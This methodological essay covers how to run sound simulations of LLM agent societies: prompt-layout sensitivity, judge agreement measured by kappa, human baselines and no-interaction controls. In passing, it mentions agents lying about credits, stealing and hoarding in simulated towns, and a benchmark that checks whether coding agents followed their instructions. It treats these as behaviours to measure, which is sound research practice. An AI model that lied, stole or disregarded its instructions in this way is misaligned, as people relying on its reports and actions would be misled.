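With GPT-5.2, agents whose persona was written as a bullet list cooperated far less than agents whose persona was written as a paragraph. The researchers ran each layout 30 times and counted each run, not each agent, as one observation, so the difference did not come from a single unusual run. A researcher who used only one layout could repeat the game a thousand times and get a precise, reproducible result that still depended on the layout. Testing a second model might not reveal the problem either, if that model were DeepSeek.

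Other design choices made little difference. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had only small effects. In a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, neither the length of the agents' memory nor how often they were active changed the results significantly.

Some sensitivity is also harmless. When Ye and colleagues started that network with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%, which changed the conversation from mostly mixed to mostly separate. But the structure of a network plausibly matters in real life too, so this sensitivity limits where a claim holds without making it an artefact. If the result depends on the layout of a persona, however, the claim is about the software.

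One proposal is to match the amount of checking to the claim. A researcher who only suggests that a behaviour is possible should still show that it does not depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. A claim about why the behaviour happens needs more variations, and advice to policymakers needs the most. Since nobody can vary everything, researchers would test the design choices most likely to affect their particular claim and list the ones they left untested, which seems a reasonable compromise.

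### How far to trust a model judge

Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading when a label is rare. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses the label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the audit's test of steering, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

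In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges labelled failures in 360 runs, and people checked only 12 of those runs. The judges agreed 80% of the time on whether a team had drawn the wrong conclusion from its evidence, but kappa was only 0.17. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed by chance in about 76% of runs, as would happen if each applied the label to one run in seven. They agreed much more closely on when information was first shared, picking the same round in 87% of cases and coming within one round of each other in 95%.

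*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found the same division between events and interpretations when it compared model judges of coding agents with three human annotators on 200 cases. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about specific matters, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, because this required tracking every action through a long log. Most claims about norms or institutions in a simulated town require this harder kind of judgement.

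Human raters can also disagree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented facts in transcripts of teams at work, and their agreement was only 0.398 on a multi-rater kappa. The model judge's agreement with the experts' majority was 0.707. The researchers take this as support for the judge, since a majority vote removes some of the individual experts' noise, and it does suggest that the judge tracks what the experts have in common. But when experts differ this much over what counts as an invented fact, researchers should test any claim that depends on the label with both a stricter and a looser definition.

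A judge's expectations can also bias its labels. For *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a model proposed names for patterns in negotiations between agents, people merged the names into a short list, and a model then used the list to label 720 games. The judge was given the result of each round as well as the conversation, so it may label an ordinary remark as a withdrawal from cooperation because the round went badly.

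*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has better safeguards. Annotators described 200 failed runs in their own words before seeing the list of labels, so their descriptions could reveal anything the list left out. The researchers also labelled 500 successful runs, using a prompt that hid the outcome. If a behaviour is just as common in successful runs as in failed ones, it probably doesn't cause failure. Researchers who study emergence could add a similar control by mixing in conversations assembled from the messages of agents that never met. If the judge also reports conformity in those conversations, its reports are weak evidence of conformity in the simulated town.

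### Claims about people and claims about agents

As with scores for diversity, the right comparison depends on the aim. A study that uses agents to learn about people needs human data, because only human data can show how much a model's habits distort the result. If the study is about agent populations themselves, perhaps because companies are about to deploy them, those habits are part of the subject. Such a study does not need human data, but it does need repeated runs, varied prompts and models, and a control in which the agents do not interact.

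*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* uses human games of Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which a group improvises a story, as a baseline for language models. It analyses 985 human games and seven played by models, each with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns as a particular human game. The simulated games had five to seven players and lasted between 69 and 502 turns. The models' groups were less creative and more cohesive than the human ones, and giving the models simple personas did not remove these differences. Matching each simulated game to a human one is a strength because it rules out an easier story or a larger group as the cause of a difference. The result is still preliminary because, although the 985 games describe people well, the models played only seven.

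Results depend on the measure as much as on the baseline. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) studied the same kind of game and scored model-written sessions at 0.007 for cohesion, against 0.105 for *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because cohesion here means the use of connecting words, such as those that express cause. Players can manage very well without them, and even books scored only 0.046. Findings on creativity also conflict, as *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports the reverse of the role-playing result on other tasks.

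A simulation can also match people on one measure but not on another. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) compared people and models in Port of Mars, a game about keeping a shared settlement alive. On one measure, the cultural groups ranked in the same order in the model data as in the human data. But the models' communitarian groups earned far fewer points than their human counterparts. The models' groups also differed in how much they spent on the shared system, while the human groups did not differ significantly. Publishing only the matching measure would make the simulation seem validated.

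Differences in how a group works may not show in its final result. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied groups that had to reach a target through their combined guesses. As human groups got close, many players stopped changing their guesses. The share who stayed completely stable rose from 4% in small groups to 19% in large ones, which left the other players fewer changes to adjust to. The models mostly kept changing their guesses throughout the game.

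Agreement with human data can itself be an artefact if the model was trained on those data. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulation that appears to predict a past event may only be reproducing it from the training data, even when the prompt leaves out names and dates. They also recommend that when agents vary less than people do, researchers make claims only about the general shape of a group pattern, not its size. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts, say from before 1950. This would rule out recall as an explanation for agreement with later experiments, but such models will differ from current ones in many other ways.

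### The same agents, alone

A control without interaction is the most direct test of a group effect. Suppose a researcher puts ten agents in a simulated town, and the number keeping more food than they need rises from two on the first day to seven by the tenth. The rise alone doesn't show that a culture of hoarding emerged, because the same agents might have started hoarding without any contact with each other.

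The researcher now gives each agent a town of its own, with the same model, persona, memory and amount of food per agent, and runs each town for the same ten days. The table shows the average number of hoarders per ten agents over 30 repetitions.

| | Day 1 | Day 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living together | 2.0 | 7.0 | +5.0 |
| Each agent alone | 2.0 | 5.5 | +3.5 |

Most of the increase happens without any company, perhaps because the agents' own diaries make them more anxious about food. Only the difference between the two changes counts as a group effect:

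$$5.0 - 3.5 = 1.5 \text{ agents out of ten}.$$

Whether that difference is reliable depends on how much the runs vary. Suppose the number of hoarders on day 10 has a standard deviation of 2 across towns and 1 across sets of ten lone agents. With 30 towns and 30 sets, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.7 to 2.3. With five of each, it would run from about −1 to 4, and the researcher could not tell whether the presence of other agents had any effect.

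Another condition can separate the effect of reading neighbours' messages from the effect of interacting with them. Each agent again lives alone, but it receives messages recorded in a different town, and nobody answers it. If this produces 6.5 hoarders, reading messages accounts for 1.0 of the difference of 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 comes from everything that needs live neighbours, such as replies and theft. Recorded neighbours are also useful for studying behaviour that cannot occur in an empty town. An agent with nobody to beg from will never lie about its credits, so finding no lies among lone agents would prove nothing.

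Researchers should then repeat the comparison with other models and reworded prompts. If putting agents together adds 1.5 hoarders with one model and none with another, the result is evidence about the first model but not yet about agent societies in general.

The same control would help explain the preparations for Lux in Emergence World. Researchers could show the false record of Lux's creation to copies of the surviving agents, each alone in its own town. If most of them wrote a letter of welcome, the letter would need no social explanation, and researchers could attribute to the group only what the agents had to do together, such as agreeing on a protocol.
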